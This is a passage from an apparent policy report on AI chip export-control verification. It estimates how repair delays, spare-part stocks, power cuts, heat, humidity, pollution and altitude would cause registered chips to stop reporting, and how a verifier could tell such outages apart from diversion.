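AI chips still reach Russia despite export controls. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 of them, worth $300 million, arrived through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. That would be enough for about 1,100 eight-chip servers. Someone who can smuggle whole servers can presumably smuggle parts too, but the report covers purchases, not repair times. Russia may also lack a repair trade as large as Shenzhen's, which grew out of a long-established gaming chip business. If so, a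 Russian operator could wait longer than a Chinese one for the same repair, although neither could turn to NVIDIA.

The table summarizes these positions, as far as the rules and reports allow.

| Operator's chips | Replacement from the maker | Spares in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with a warranty in an unrestricted country | Usual during the warranty, normally three years | As many as the operator buys |
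| Licensed H200s in China | Apparently legal, one for one, unless the license forbids it | Only the stock that came with the original authorization |
| Smuggled chips in China | Illegal | Whatever the gray market offers |
| Chips in Iran or Russia | Illegal unless that country's sanctions rules list an exception | Whatever the gray market offers |

### What a long wait does to the missing share

Suppose an operator has 1,250 servers with 10,000 chips in total, and the servers fail as often as those in RSC-2, Meta's smaller cluster, which had 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days. The operator would have about 2.9 failures a day. If a quick reset fixes nine in ten failures and the rest need a new part, an average of 0.29 servers a day would start waiting for a part.

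The average number of servers waiting for parts is the number that start waiting each day multiplied by the length of the wait in days. About 0.9 servers are waiting at any time if parts arrive in 3 days, and 17.6 if parts take 60 days. If the whole server is off while it waits, about 7 chips are silent in the first case and about 140 in the second.

The same calculation can separate the effect of fragile chips from that of slow repairs. The last column of this table triples the failure rate to model the case where gray-market chips are much less reliable.

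| Wait for a part | Servers waiting at 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days | Servers waiting at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 14 days | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| 60 days | 17.6 | 52.7 |

With a 3-day wait, fewer than three servers would be waiting at any time even if chips failed three times as often. Without slower repairs, the failure rate would have to be 20 times as high for 17.6 servers to be waiting. A verifier with limited time would therefore learn more by asking how long parts take to arrive than by investigating whether smuggled chips are fragile.

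A verifier that assumed a 3-day wait would probably misread an operator with a 60-day wait, whose normal number of waiting servers would look almost impossible. If failures are independent, an operator with a 3-day wait has more than four servers waiting on only about one day in 500. An honest operator with a 60-day wait usually has between 10 and 26.

A sudden slowdown in the supply of parts would also look suspicious. Suppose a crackdown lengthens the wait for parts from 3 days to 60. For the next two months, about two servers go silent each week and hardly any return, as if the operator were moving them to a secret site. Then parts begin to arrive, and the number of silent servers levels off at about 18. A verifier that knew when the crackdown began could at least check whether the number started rising then.

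The 60-day wait is an assumption, and the true wait could be shorter for many Chinese operators. Grunewald and Fist found that buyers of smuggled chips in 2024 typically waited weeks rather than months, although the 2026 crackdown may have lengthened the wait. Repair could be even faster. This example operator would need about nine repairs a month, and one Shenzhen firm could handle 500. Reuters didn't report how long the firms took, but an operator in Shenzhen might well get a chip back sooner than a fully authorized operator in a remote country could get one through customs. Repair times would then vary among gray-market operators, and some would be quite short.

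### Keeping spares

A stock of spares shortens the outage because the technician can install a part immediately and order another to refill the shelf. The server waits only when the shelf is empty. Suppose the operator in the example uses one type of part and orders a replacement whenever it takes one. With a 60-day delivery time and independent failures, the average number of servers waiting would be:

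| Target number of spares | Average number of servers waiting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.1 |

The operator needs about 18 spares to cover the parts on order on average, and a few more for unlucky months. With 25 spares, it would have fewer servers waiting for parts than an operator with 3-day deliveries and no stock. Real servers contain many types of part, so the operator would need enough of each and would have to guess which ones would fail.

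Stocking spare parts is easier for rich operators and for those whose export licenses included plenty of spares. A gray-market operator can only build a stock by buying more hardware at gray-market prices. If the maker sells the needed part only as part of a complete server, a spare could cost as much as a server.

Spare chips on the shelf are also silent. With a target of 18 spares, the operator would have about two on the shelf on an average day and the rest on order. The 1.5 waiting servers contain 12 chips, so about 14 chips would be silent, compared with 140 if the operator had no spares. This assumes the verifier has removed each broken chip from the register. If broken chips stay on the register, the operator adds about 107 silent chips a year even though nearly all its servers are working.

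### Stripping dead servers for parts

An operator that can't buy spares can take them from its own broken servers. Suppose eight servers are out of service, each because one of its eight chips has failed. A technician can take the seven good chips from one server and use them to repair the other seven. The number of chips out of service then falls from 64 to the 8 that failed.

If the example operator received no parts for a year and left every broken server as it was, it would end the year with about 100 dead servers, or roughly 800 silent chips. If it instead stripped broken servers efficiently for parts, and every failure involved a single chip, it would lose only about 107 chips and 13 servers. A verifier comparing two operators that differed in this way would have to explain why one had nearly eight times as many silent chips as the other, even if it knew that neither had access to parts.

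Stripping broken servers for parts works less well when the same part has failed in all of them, such as the board that carries all eight chips. IBM found that failures of this board were the main cause of its host crashes. Moving chips between machines also takes skill, and each move risks damaging a connector or installing a cooling plate badly, so an inexperienced operator might break a second server while trying to fix the first.

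Stripping a server for parts also spreads its serial numbers across other machines. A server's case has a serial number, its boards and chips can have their own, and the manufacturer can record which chips left the factory in which case. After the technician in the example has finished, seven chips from one server are in seven others, and the original case is empty. If the verifier's register lists servers, one server is missing and seven contain a chip that doesn't belong there. If it lists chips by the keys inside them, every working chip still reports correctly, and only its position has changed. A register for countries where stripping is common would therefore need to track individual chips.

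Warranty databases have the same weakness. Bloomberg could trace the Shanghai rack to its manufacturer because the loan documents gave its serial number. If someone had replaced some of the chips, that number would still have identified the rack, but it would no longer have reliably shown which chips were inside.

Repair firms can scatter chips and their parts across locations and customers. A chip registered to an operator in Beijing might stop reporting for a month, send a few reports from a test room in Shenzhen, stop again and then return. This could be an ordinary repair, but the same record would fit an operator that had lent the chip to someone else. If the firm decided the chip wasn't worth repairing, it might keep the board for parts, which could end up in several other customers' chips.

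An operator that uses a gray-market repair firm might be unable to prove that a missing chip is dead. Under License Exception RPL, someone has to destroy or return the old part, which should leave some record for a verifier to ask about. A gray-market repair may leave only a receipt from a firm that wants to stay anonymous. An operator that expected inspections could keep every dead chip in a labeled box so that an inspector could match the chip's markings to the register, but it would forgo what the repair firm would have paid for the parts.

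## Power cuts and poor electricity supply

A power cut can make every chip in a building go silent at once, regardless of the chips' age or how easily the operator can get parts. Some national grids fail far more often than others, but most data centers have backup power. Grid statistics are therefore a better guide to how often households lose power than to how often AI chips do.

### How often the grid fails

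Utilities use two standard measures of outages. SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the total time the average customer spends without power in a month or year. SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions the average customer has in the same period. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average length of an interruption.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) that American customers averaged 11 hours without power in 2024, across 1.5 interruptions. Hurricanes and other major events accounted for 80 percent of those hours. EIA's average for 2022 was 5.6 hours, so weather can nearly double a country's figure in two years. Within the country, customers in South Carolina, which Hurricane Helene hit, lost power for nearly 53 hours in 2024, while those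 in Arizona and Massachusetts lost it for less than two. EIA found that customers in Puerto Rico averaged 36 hours without power in 2025, even excluding major events.

Kenya's grid is much weaker. The *Biannual Statistics Report* (2026) from EPRA, the country's energy regulator, gives a SAIDI of 8.39 hours per month and a SAIFI of 3.52 interruptions per month for the second half of 2025. These monthly figures are similar to the American figures for a whole year. At that rate, an average Kenyan customer would have about 42 interruptions and 101 hours without power a year. The regulator's SAIDI target is 1.5 hours a month.

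Citing the regulator's findings, Profit (2026) reported that every distribution company in Pakistan missed its SAIDI target in the 2025 financial year. The regulator also objected that companies continued load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers) even though they had enough power to distribute. It began legal action against five companies. Outages in Pakistan therefore result partly from how utilities choose to run the grid.

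The table shows what these averages would mean for a data center with no backup power that lost electricity as often as an average customer.

| Place and period | Hours without power per year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 5.6 | 0.06% |
| United States, 2024 | 11 | 0.13% |
| Puerto Rico, 2025, without major events | 36 | 0.4% |
| South Carolina, 2024 | nearly 53 | 0.6% |
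| Kenya, at the rate of late 2025 | 101 | 1.1% |

The last column divides the hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A site without backup would be silent 1.1 percent of the time with 100 hours of outages a year, and 0.01 percent with one hour. But its chips would all lose power together, so a verifier that checked once a day would find the whole site silent about four times a year with 100 hours of outages, and about once in 24 years with one hour.

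These shares assume that every server starts reporting again as soon as the power returns. If servers took another two hours to restart after each of Kenya's 42 yearly interruptions, the site would send no reports for about 185 hours, or 2.1 percent of the year.

### From the grid to the chip

A disturbance may start as a voltage sag, a dip in the supply that can last a fraction of a second. Servers can tolerate only very short sags, so data centers put a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the servers. If the grid doesn't recover, the batteries typically power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and a transfer switch then connects the generators to the building. If all of this works, the chips keep reporting to the verifier without interruption.

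A voltage sag can make a data center disconnect from the grid. In July 2024, about 1.5 gigawatts of voltage-sensitive data-center load in Northern Virginia stopped drawing power from the grid within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together. Any site whose batteries and generators took over could have kept its chips running throughout. EIA's SAIDI doesn't include momentary interruptions, so a site can have many such disturbances on a grid with good statistics.

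Backup equipment fails too. In the Uptime Institute survey that Donnellan and colleagues analyzed, 129 operators each named up to three of the most common causes of their power-related outages. UPS failures were the most common answer, at 39 percent, then transfer switches at 34 percent and generators at 28 percent. Lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems can also catch fire, and they have contributed to a gradual rise in major data-center fires in recent years, although the rise may partly reflect the number of new buildings.

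If the batteries run out before another source takes over, every server shuts down. Recovery can take much longer than the power cut because staff have to restart systems, make stored data consistent again and repair damaged equipment. The verifier would then see all the site's servers go offline at once and return gradually, though perhaps some would never come back.

### Do power cuts damage servers?

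The best evidence on lasting damage is an old study, *Reading between the lines of failure logs* (El-Sayed and Schroeder, 2013), which used nine years of failure records from ten computing clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the month after a power outage, a voltage spike, a UPS failure or the failure of its own power supply, a server was 5 to 10 times as likely to have a hardware failure as in a random month.

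The increase in failures varied by part. After outages, failures of node boards (the main circuit boards in the servers) and power supplies were 16 to 20 times as likely as in a random month. Memory failures were 5 times as likely after outages and almost 14 times as likely after power spikes. Processor failures showed no clear increase. AI chips might be as resilient as processors, but they sit on boards with their own power circuits, and a verifier would lose contact with a healthy chip if its board failed.

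About a quarter of the affected servers also needed unscheduled maintenance within a month of an outage or spike, nearly 90 times the usual frequency. Suppose a site with 1,000 servers loses power for 2.4 hours, the average length of an interruption in Kenya. The cut causes 100 server-days of downtime. If 250 servers then need maintenance and each is out for two days, that adds another 500 server-days. If each is out for 20 days because parts are slow to arrive, it adds 5,000. The damage could therefore account for far more missing reports than the power cut, especially for an operator with slow repairs.

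That example probably overstates the damage on a weak grid. If a quarter of the servers failed after each of 3.5 interruptions a month, most of the site would need maintenance every month. Weak parts presumably fail in the first few cuts, leaving sturdier ones. Some of the extra maintenance at Los Alamos may also have come from technicians finding older faults when they inspected servers after an outage. The study shows that failures follow power problems, but it can't show how many the power problems caused.

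El-Sayed and Schroeder also found that software failures were 45 times as likely in the week after an outage. Most of the software failures after power problems involved shared storage. A server with such a fault might still attest if its reporting software can start without the storage. No comparable study of modern AI servers seems to be public, so a verifier could use the Los Alamos multipliers as a reason to expect some damage, but not to set an allowance.

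### Why grid figures exaggerate the risk

SAIDI averages over homes and small businesses, many of which are at the end of long local lines where a falling tree can cut the supply. A large AI data center usually connects at a higher voltage, closer to the main transmission network, and may also have a second grid connection or its own power plant.

Backup power matters more. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) found that 44 percent of respondents most commonly use "2N" power equipment, which is twice what the site needs, and another 40 percent use "N+1", which adds one spare unit. With either arrangement, a grid outage normally shuts down the site only if something else also goes wrong.

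For a site with backup power, the number of interruptions can matter more than their length, because every interruption tests the batteries, switches and generators. If the backup failed in 1 percent of interruptions and each failure took the site offline for 12 hours, Kenya's 42 interruptions a year would cause about five hours of downtime. That is 0.06 percent of the year, one-twentieth of the figure for a site without backup. The United States' 1.5 interruptions a year would cause about 11 minutes. The ratio between the two countries is still large, but both figures are small compared with the 1 percent of servers that would be out of service at a rate of 5 failures per 1,000 server-days and a two-day repair time.

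The 1 percent figure is invented, and a poorly maintained site could do much worse. A very long outage can also use up the fuel, and Donnellan and colleagues warn that a grid failure can disrupt diesel deliveries. They also say it is unclear how reliable large on-site power plants will be, especially when data-center owners rather than utilities run them. Operators of training sites have some reason to spend less on backup power, because a training run can restart from saved work, while a service with waiting customers can't. An AI site with little backup on a good grid could therefore go silent more often than a well-protected one on a bad grid.

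### Power as a cause of data-center outages

Surveys of operators show that power is a common problem even at professional sites. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 56 percent of respondents named power as the primary cause of their latest impactful outage, compared with 45 percent in 2025. Only 85 operators answered the question in 2026 and 96 in 2025, so the 11-point rise could easily be due to chance. Uptime Institute also thinks the 2025 result was unusually low.

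These percentages are shares of outages, so they don't show how often power fails. The respondents also come from seven world regions. An even split would give each region about 12 answers, too few to tell whether power causes more outages in Africa than in Europe.

Uptime Institute doesn't count the grid as a cause of outages. It assumes that a resilient data center can supply its own power, so if the grid fails and a generator doesn't start, it counts the generator as the cause. This classification makes sense for engineers who want to prevent the next outage, but a verifier comparing states can't tell from it that a generator in Kenya has to start many more times a year than one in Massachusetts.

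### Load swings from AI training

AI training can also disturb the power supply. During a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a power supply for AI racks, shows a rack's demand suddenly dropping by 80 percent. *From Barrier to Bridge* reports that demand across a large site can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, saves its work or recovers from a fault.

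Generators have to match demand continuously, and they can't easily follow such rapid changes. The timing of the changes matters as well as their size. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) analyzes how slow, regular swings in training power can excite electromechanical modes, the natural oscillations of a grid's generators against each other. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

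A small grid would have more trouble absorbing these swings. *From Barrier to Bridge* puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts. Kenya's night-time demand was about 1,400 megawatts in late 2025, according to EPRA, so even a 300-megawatt campus would increase it by more than a fifth. If the power draw of all its racks fell by 80 percent together, the grid would lose 240 megawatts of demand almost at once. The campus might then be disconnected, since disconnecting unstable loads protects the grid. An operator could therefore have more power interruptions than its neighbors because of its own training runs.

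EasyRider's prototype can prevent this by spreading the change in demand over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps power use up during pauses in training, and warns that swings might otherwise damage power equipment. These papers make the risk credible, but they don't show how often load swings break servers or take sites offline. The software might also make verification harder, because power readings would differ less between chips that are training and chips that are waiting.

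### Checking an operator's explanation

A verifier can check a claimed power cut more easily than a claim that one chip burned out, because thousands of chips stop responding within minutes and other people lose power too. The utility should have a record, neighboring businesses can confirm the cut, and satellite images may show a dark city at night. If the verifier doesn't trust the state's utility, it could ask a neighboring country on the same grid, whose instruments might have recorded the disturbance.

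These checks work less well when the fault is inside the building. If a UPS fails, the neighbors still have power and the grid's records look normal. The site's electricity meter could still help, since it should show a sharp drop in demand when the servers stop. An operator could also exploit a real blackout by running on generators while blocking its chips' reports. The grid's records would match the operator's account, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as fuel deliveries or the generators' logs.

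Confirming the time of a power cut also doesn't show which servers it damaged. If 950 of 1,000 servers come back, the operator may say the other 50 burned out, and the utility can't confirm that. A verifier could reasonably accept the first few hours of silence based on grid records, then ask to inspect a sample of the servers that stayed silent.

War damage is an extreme cause of power loss. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said that the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and that fighting the fires had caused water damage (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). It first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day (The National,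 *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026).

Six months later, the data centers were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). AWS said then that it could not reactivate several of them, Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported. It is unclear how many AI chips the data centers held. If a verifier had registered chips there, it could easily have confirmed the attack from news reports and satellite images. It would have had more trouble finding out which chips survived the fire and water, and whether anyone had since moved the working ones elsewhere.

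## Heat, polluted air and altitude

Heat, damp and dirty air usually damage hardware more slowly than a power cut does. They can raise a site's failure rate slightly all year, or do no visible harm for a year and then break many machines in one summer. Outdoor conditions vary widely between states, but the conditions around the hardware depend on how the operator cools the building and filters its air.

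### Outdoor, inlet and chip temperature

Weather records give the outdoor temperature, but only the inlet and chip temperatures affect the hardware. The inlet temperature is that of the air entering the front of a server, or of the coolant entering a liquid-cooled server. The chip is hotter because it turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A cooling system can keep both temperatures almost independent of the weather.

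Suppose it is 32 °C outside a data center in Singapore, the cooling system delivers air at 22 °C, and the chips run at 62 °C. In Norway it is 5 °C outside, but the operator reuses warm air from the servers and lets the inlet temperature reach 30 °C to save electricity. The same chips doing the same work would then run at about 70 °C. A verifier that set its baseline from weather records would allow for more failures in Singapore, even though the chips in Norway run hotter.

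### What the Arrhenius formula can and can't predict

Engineers often estimate the effect of heat with the Arrhenius formula, which comes from chemistry. Many kinds of wear happen only when particles have enough energy to cross a barrier. The height of that barrier is the activation energy, Ea, in electronvolts (eV). The speed of the process is proportional to exp(−Ea/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. Dividing the speed at a higher temperature, T₂, by the speed at a lower one, T₁, gives the acceleration factor:

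AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

If a chip warms from 60 to 70 °C, T₁ is 333.15 and T₂ is 343.15, so (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)/k is about 1.015. For a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the exponent is 0.71 and failures become about 2.0 times as frequent. With 0.3 eV, the exponent is 0.30 and they become about 1.4 times as frequent.

The formula describes one failure mechanism at a time, but a server can fail in many ways. Suppose a server model has 5 failures per 1,000 server-days. Two come from a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, one comes from a mechanism with 0.3 eV, and two come from driver bugs unaffected by heat. A rise of ten degrees would increase the total to about 7.4, or by roughly half. With a different mix of causes, the same rise could double the total or hardly change it, and operators rarely know the mix.

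A server's parts run at different temperatures. Extra heat can slow some kinds of damage, such as corrosion, because warming a room without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. Many processors slow down to prevent damage when they get too hot, so a verifier might still receive every report from an overheated chip.

### ASHRAE's failure factors

The best-known estimates for whole servers come from the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE, 2011). ASHRAE added new classes to its data-center guidelines because some operators want maximum reliability and others want to cool with outdoor air all year. It also published factors showing how the failure rate changes with inlet temperature, relative to a server that always takes in air at 20 °C. Upsite, a company that sells airflow equipment, reproduces these factors in *Airflow Management Considerations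 for a New Data Center*, with separate columns for servers that are better or worse than average.

| Inlet temperature | Better servers | Average servers | Worse servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20 °C | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 25 °C | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| 30 °C | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.63 |
| 35 °C | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.74 |
| 45 °C | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.84 |

An average server that takes in air at 35 °C would therefore fail 55 percent more often than one at 20 °C. The increase gets smaller as the air gets hotter. Warming the air from 15 to 25 °C raises the failure rate by 72 percent, but warming it from 35 to 45 °C raises it by 14 percent. No single activation energy fits both increases when the Arrhenius formula is applied to inlet temperatures, because the first would require about 0.4 eV and the second about 0.1 eV. One possible reason is that fans speed up in warm air,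 so the parts inside warm less than the air does.

To estimate a site's yearly failure rate, ASHRAE weights the factor for each temperature by the share of the year that the servers spend at it. A site that spent half the year at 15 °C and half at 25 °C would have a factor of (0.72 + 1.24)/2, or 0.98, slightly lower than the factor for a constant 20 °C. This averaging is why cooling without refrigeration appears to raise failure rates very little in American cities with cold winters. ASHRAE (2015) calculated almost the same failure rate for Chicago as for a constant 20 °C, and ASHRAE (2011) calculated a rate only 1.9 percent higher than that baseline for Washington, D.C.

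A tropical site has no cold months to bring the average down. If its servers took in air at 30 °C all year, its factor would be 1.42. With 5 failures per 1,000 server-days and two-day repairs, that would raise the share of servers out for repair from about 1.0 to 1.4 percent. Uncooled tropical air could easily matter less than slow repairs, if the factors apply to AI servers.

That is a big assumption. The factors describe "volume servers", ordinary mass-market machines, running continuously at one inlet temperature, according to the table captions reproduced in Dickens's *The X-Factor*. They are also purely relative, and ASHRAE doesn't disclose the failure rate at 20 °C, according to Upsite's *What Is the Difference Between ASHRAE’s Recommended and Allowable Data Center Environmental Limits?* A verifier would have to get that rate from the operator's own records, which would already reflect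 the operator's usual temperature.

### Field studies of temperature

The main field studies are now old. *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2012) analyzed records from Google, Los Alamos National Laboratory and SciNet, a Canadian supercomputing center. Models in use at the time predicted that failures would roughly double with every 10 to 15 °C rise in temperature.

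Google's disks didn't follow that prediction. The records covered five disk models in 19 data centers between 2007 and 2009. Below 50 °C, the failure rate rose linearly with temperature, and an extra ten degrees would increase it by about 10 percent. An earlier Google study found fewer failures in warmer disks. El-Sayed and colleagues suspect this was because it combined different models, some of which ran cool and failed often.

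The results for whole servers are more relevant to a verifier. In one Los Alamos cluster with temperature sensors on its motherboards, servers averaging 30 to 41 °C had no more hardware outages or downtime than those averaging 22 to 30 °C. In other Los Alamos clusters and at SciNet, machines at the top of a rack, where the air is usually warmer, failed no more often than those at the bottom. Heat mattered much more on Titan, where the cards had a defective resistor, so a weak part can make a design far more sensitive to heat.

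In the cluster with sensors, servers whose temperature varied a lot had significantly more outages than those with steady temperatures. The swings may have stressed the parts. But uneven workloads also make temperatures swing, so the swings could be a sign of hard use rather than the cause of the outages.

El-Sayed and colleagues also found that disks of the same model could fail at very different rates in different data centers, even at the same temperature. Age and workload didn't change how the disks responded to heat, and the researchers had no data on humidity or power quality.

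### Humidity in nine Microsoft data centers

*Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) did include humidity data. It covered 1.07 million disks in nine Microsoft data centers over periods of 1.5 to 4 years. Some of the buildings were "free-cooled", meaning large fans blew filtered outdoor air straight through the servers. Others kept outdoor air separate from the air inside and used either chillers, which cool water with refrigeration, or cooling towers with chillers as backup.

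The researchers called a data center hot if its internal temperature was above 24 °C at least 10 percent of the time, and humid if its relative humidity was above 60 percent at least 10 percent of the time.

| Conditions inside | Cooling | Disks that failed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cool and dry | Chillers | 1.5% |
| Cool and dry | Cooling towers | 2.1% |
| Cool and dry | Outdoor air | 1.8% |
| Hot and dry | Chillers | 2.0% |
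| Hot and dry | Cooling towers | 2.3% |
| Hot and humid (four sites) | Outdoor air | 3.1%, 5.1%, 5.1%, 5.4% |

Hot, dry sites had failure rates close to those of cool ones, while the humid sites had rates up to 3.6 times the lowest rate. The free-cooled site in a cold region had a rate of only 1.8 percent, so outdoor air wasn't harmful everywhere.

A disk's moving parts are sealed, but its controller board and connector are exposed to the air. Among disks of the most popular model at each site, controller and connection problems caused 66 percent of failures at one humid site and 33 percent at a hot, dry one. The humid site's disks survived their first summer without trouble, but in the second summer they failed at four to five times the usual daily rate for about three months. Technicians found corrosion on the failed disks. Manousakis and colleagues infer that each humid period shortens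 a disk's life and that the damage becomes visible only later.

This is good evidence that something in damp outdoor air damages exposed electronics. It is weaker evidence that moisture alone does, because all four humid sites were also hot and used outdoor air, which could have brought in corrosive gases. Unlike the Los Alamos results, the Microsoft data gave no sign that temperature swings cause failures. But at the humid site studied in detail, temperatures varied most when the air was dry, which may have hidden any damage from the swings.

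Disks contribute little to the failure rates of AI servers. If a server had eight such disks and stopped working whenever one failed, an annual disk failure rate of 1.5 percent would add about 0.3 failures per 1,000 server-days, and 5.4 percent would add about 1.2. Meta's two clusters had 2.34 and 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days from all causes. But AI servers also contain thousands of exposed contacts and small components. If damp air multiplied all their hardware failures by 3.6, a rate of 5 per 1,000 server-days would rise to 18. The Microsoft study doesn't support assuming such a large effect, because disks caused an average of 89 percent of the component failures it counted and it didn't examine AI chips.

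An older Intel experiment was more reassuring. DatacenterDynamics reports that in 2008 the company ran 450 servers for ten months on unfiltered outdoor air, kept between about 18 and 33 °C, and another 450 in an ordinary air-conditioned room. The failure rate was "just two percent more" with outdoor air, which could mean either two percentage points (nine more failed servers) or a 2 percent increase in a low failure rate. Ten months would also have been too short to detect the damage seen at Microsoft's humid site.

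None of these numbers applies directly to liquid-cooled AI servers. Coolant can hold the chips at a steady temperature while network cards and power supplies remain exposed to the room's air. A blocked coolant channel could also overheat one chip without changing the inlet air temperature. To set an allowance for such servers in the tropics, a verifier would need failure records that include the coolant temperature and humidity at each site.

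### Sulfur and dust

Polluted air can damage electronics even at moderate temperatures. ASHRAE (2009) issued a white paper after hardware failures rose in data centers with high levels of sulfur-bearing gases. It advised operators to monitor gases and dust as well as temperature and humidity, especially near factories and other sources of pollution.

The gases can corrode copper on a circuit board, and the corroded copper can spread until it connects two separate lines and causes a short circuit. They can also turn silver in small components into silver sulfide, which breaks the circuit, as happened to the resistors on Titan's cards. IBM's *Effectively applying the expanded ASHRAE guidelines in your data center* states that copper corrodes faster as relative humidity rises. A site where the air is both damp and polluted may therefore have more failures than one would predict from either problem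 alone.

Dust can also corrode metal. It can clog fans and the fins that carry heat away from a chip, and if it conducts electricity, it can short-circuit a board. Some conductive particles come from inside the building, where tiny hairs of zinc, called whiskers, can grow on galvanized metal and break off into the air.

An operator can measure corrosive gases cheaply with strips of copper and silver called coupons. ASHRAE advises every data center to leave some in the room for 30 days and then measure the layer of corrosion, which should be thinner than 300 ångströms (30 nanometers) on copper and 200 (20 nanometers) on silver. Research for ASHRAE found that silver gives better warning than copper. ASHRAE considers this especially significant where pollution and humidity are high, since an operator there that tested only copper might wrongly conclude that its air was safe.

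These limits don't provide a failure rate. ASHRAE (2020) says they are based on the assumption that equipment shouldn't fail early if corrosion stays below them and the temperature and humidity stay within the recommended range, and it acknowledges that the supporting data are limited. If a coupon showed 600 ångströms of corrosion, a verifier would have good reason to believe an operator who reported corroded boards, but couldn't conclude that failures had doubled.

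The coupons could still be useful in an inspection, because the verifier can bring its own. If the operator blamed corrosion for a cluster of servers that had stopped responding, inspectors could put coupons beside the racks and examine some of the boards. Clean coupons wouldn't disprove the operator's account, though, because boards can fail months after the source of the pollution has gone, for example if a factory upwind has closed.

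### Altitude and cosmic rays

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons. The air below absorbs many of them, so more neutrons reach a computer on a mountain than one at sea level. When a neutron hits a memory cell, it can release enough electric charge to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The cell is usually undamaged and works normally once the computer writes new data to it.

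Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems*, compared two American supercomputers with nearly identical memory. Hopper was in Oakland, California, 43 feet above sea level. Cielo was in Los Alamos, New Mexico, at 7,320 feet, or about 2,230 meters, which is roughly the altitude of Mexico City. The flow of neutrons, relative to New York City, was 0.91 in Oakland and 5.53 in Los Alamos, a sixfold difference. (Latitude and longitude also affect the flow, so Mexico City's wouldn't necessarily match.)

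The effect on main memory varied by manufacturer. Temporary faults were 2.9 times as frequent at Los Alamos as in Oakland in one manufacturer's memory, 1.7 times as frequent in another's, and slightly less frequent in a third's.

Memory inside the processor responded more consistently to altitude. *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory*, an earlier study by Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues, compared Cielo with Jaguar, a supercomputer at about 850 feet in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Los Alamos had 4.39 times the neutron flow of Oak Ridge, and Cielo's on-chip memory had 2.3 to 3.5 times as many faults per bit as Jaguar's. For the largest on-chip memory, Computerworld's *SC13* reported 735 temporary faults on Cielo for every 219 on Jaguar, a ratio of 3.4.

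Very few of these faults would stop a server, because computers store extra bits with their data and use them to detect and correct errors. Cielo could correct any error confined to one memory chip. Its larger on-chip memories also had strong error correction. Their rate of uncorrected errors was about 0.9 times Hopper's in one structure and 1.3 times in another, despite the sixfold difference in neutrons. Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues conclude that a well-designed computer need not be less reliable at high altitude.

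Even without error correction, memory faults would cause few failures. Each main-memory chip in Cielo had about 40 faults per billion hours from all causes, and each one in Hopper had 25. For a server with 288 chips, that is about 0.28 faults per 1,000 server-days at Cielo's rate and 0.17 at Hopper's. AI servers have much more memory, so they could have more faults. But if a neutron crashes a server, a restart usually fixes it.

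However, error logs could mislead the verifier. One permanently damaged memory cell can produce thousands of logged errors, while a neutron strike typically produces only a few. Hopper logged about four times as many memory errors as Cielo even though it had fewer faults. A verifier that counted errors would therefore have made a larger allowance for Hopper, which was at sea level, than for Cielo.

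Differences in equipment can also be mistaken for effects of location. Some racks on Cielo had more memory faults than others. *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory* traces most of the difference to the racks' different mixes of memory brands, whose fault rates varied by a factor of about four. Before attributing a difference in failure rates between two states to climate or altitude, a verifier would have to check that their operators used the same parts.

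The thin air at high altitude carries away less heat, so fans have to move more of it or the operator has to lower the room temperature. Experienced operators make this adjustment routinely, but a novice that copied its settings from a site at sea level could overheat its chips.

### What better cooling and filtering would cost

Researchers have directly measured higher disk failure rates at humid, free-cooled sites and higher memory fault rates at altitude, and their measurements show that moderate heat has little effect on ordinary servers. ASHRAE's results for Chicago and Washington come from models that combine weather records with its failure factors. Operators can measure exposure to corrosive gases much better than anyone can predict the resulting failures.

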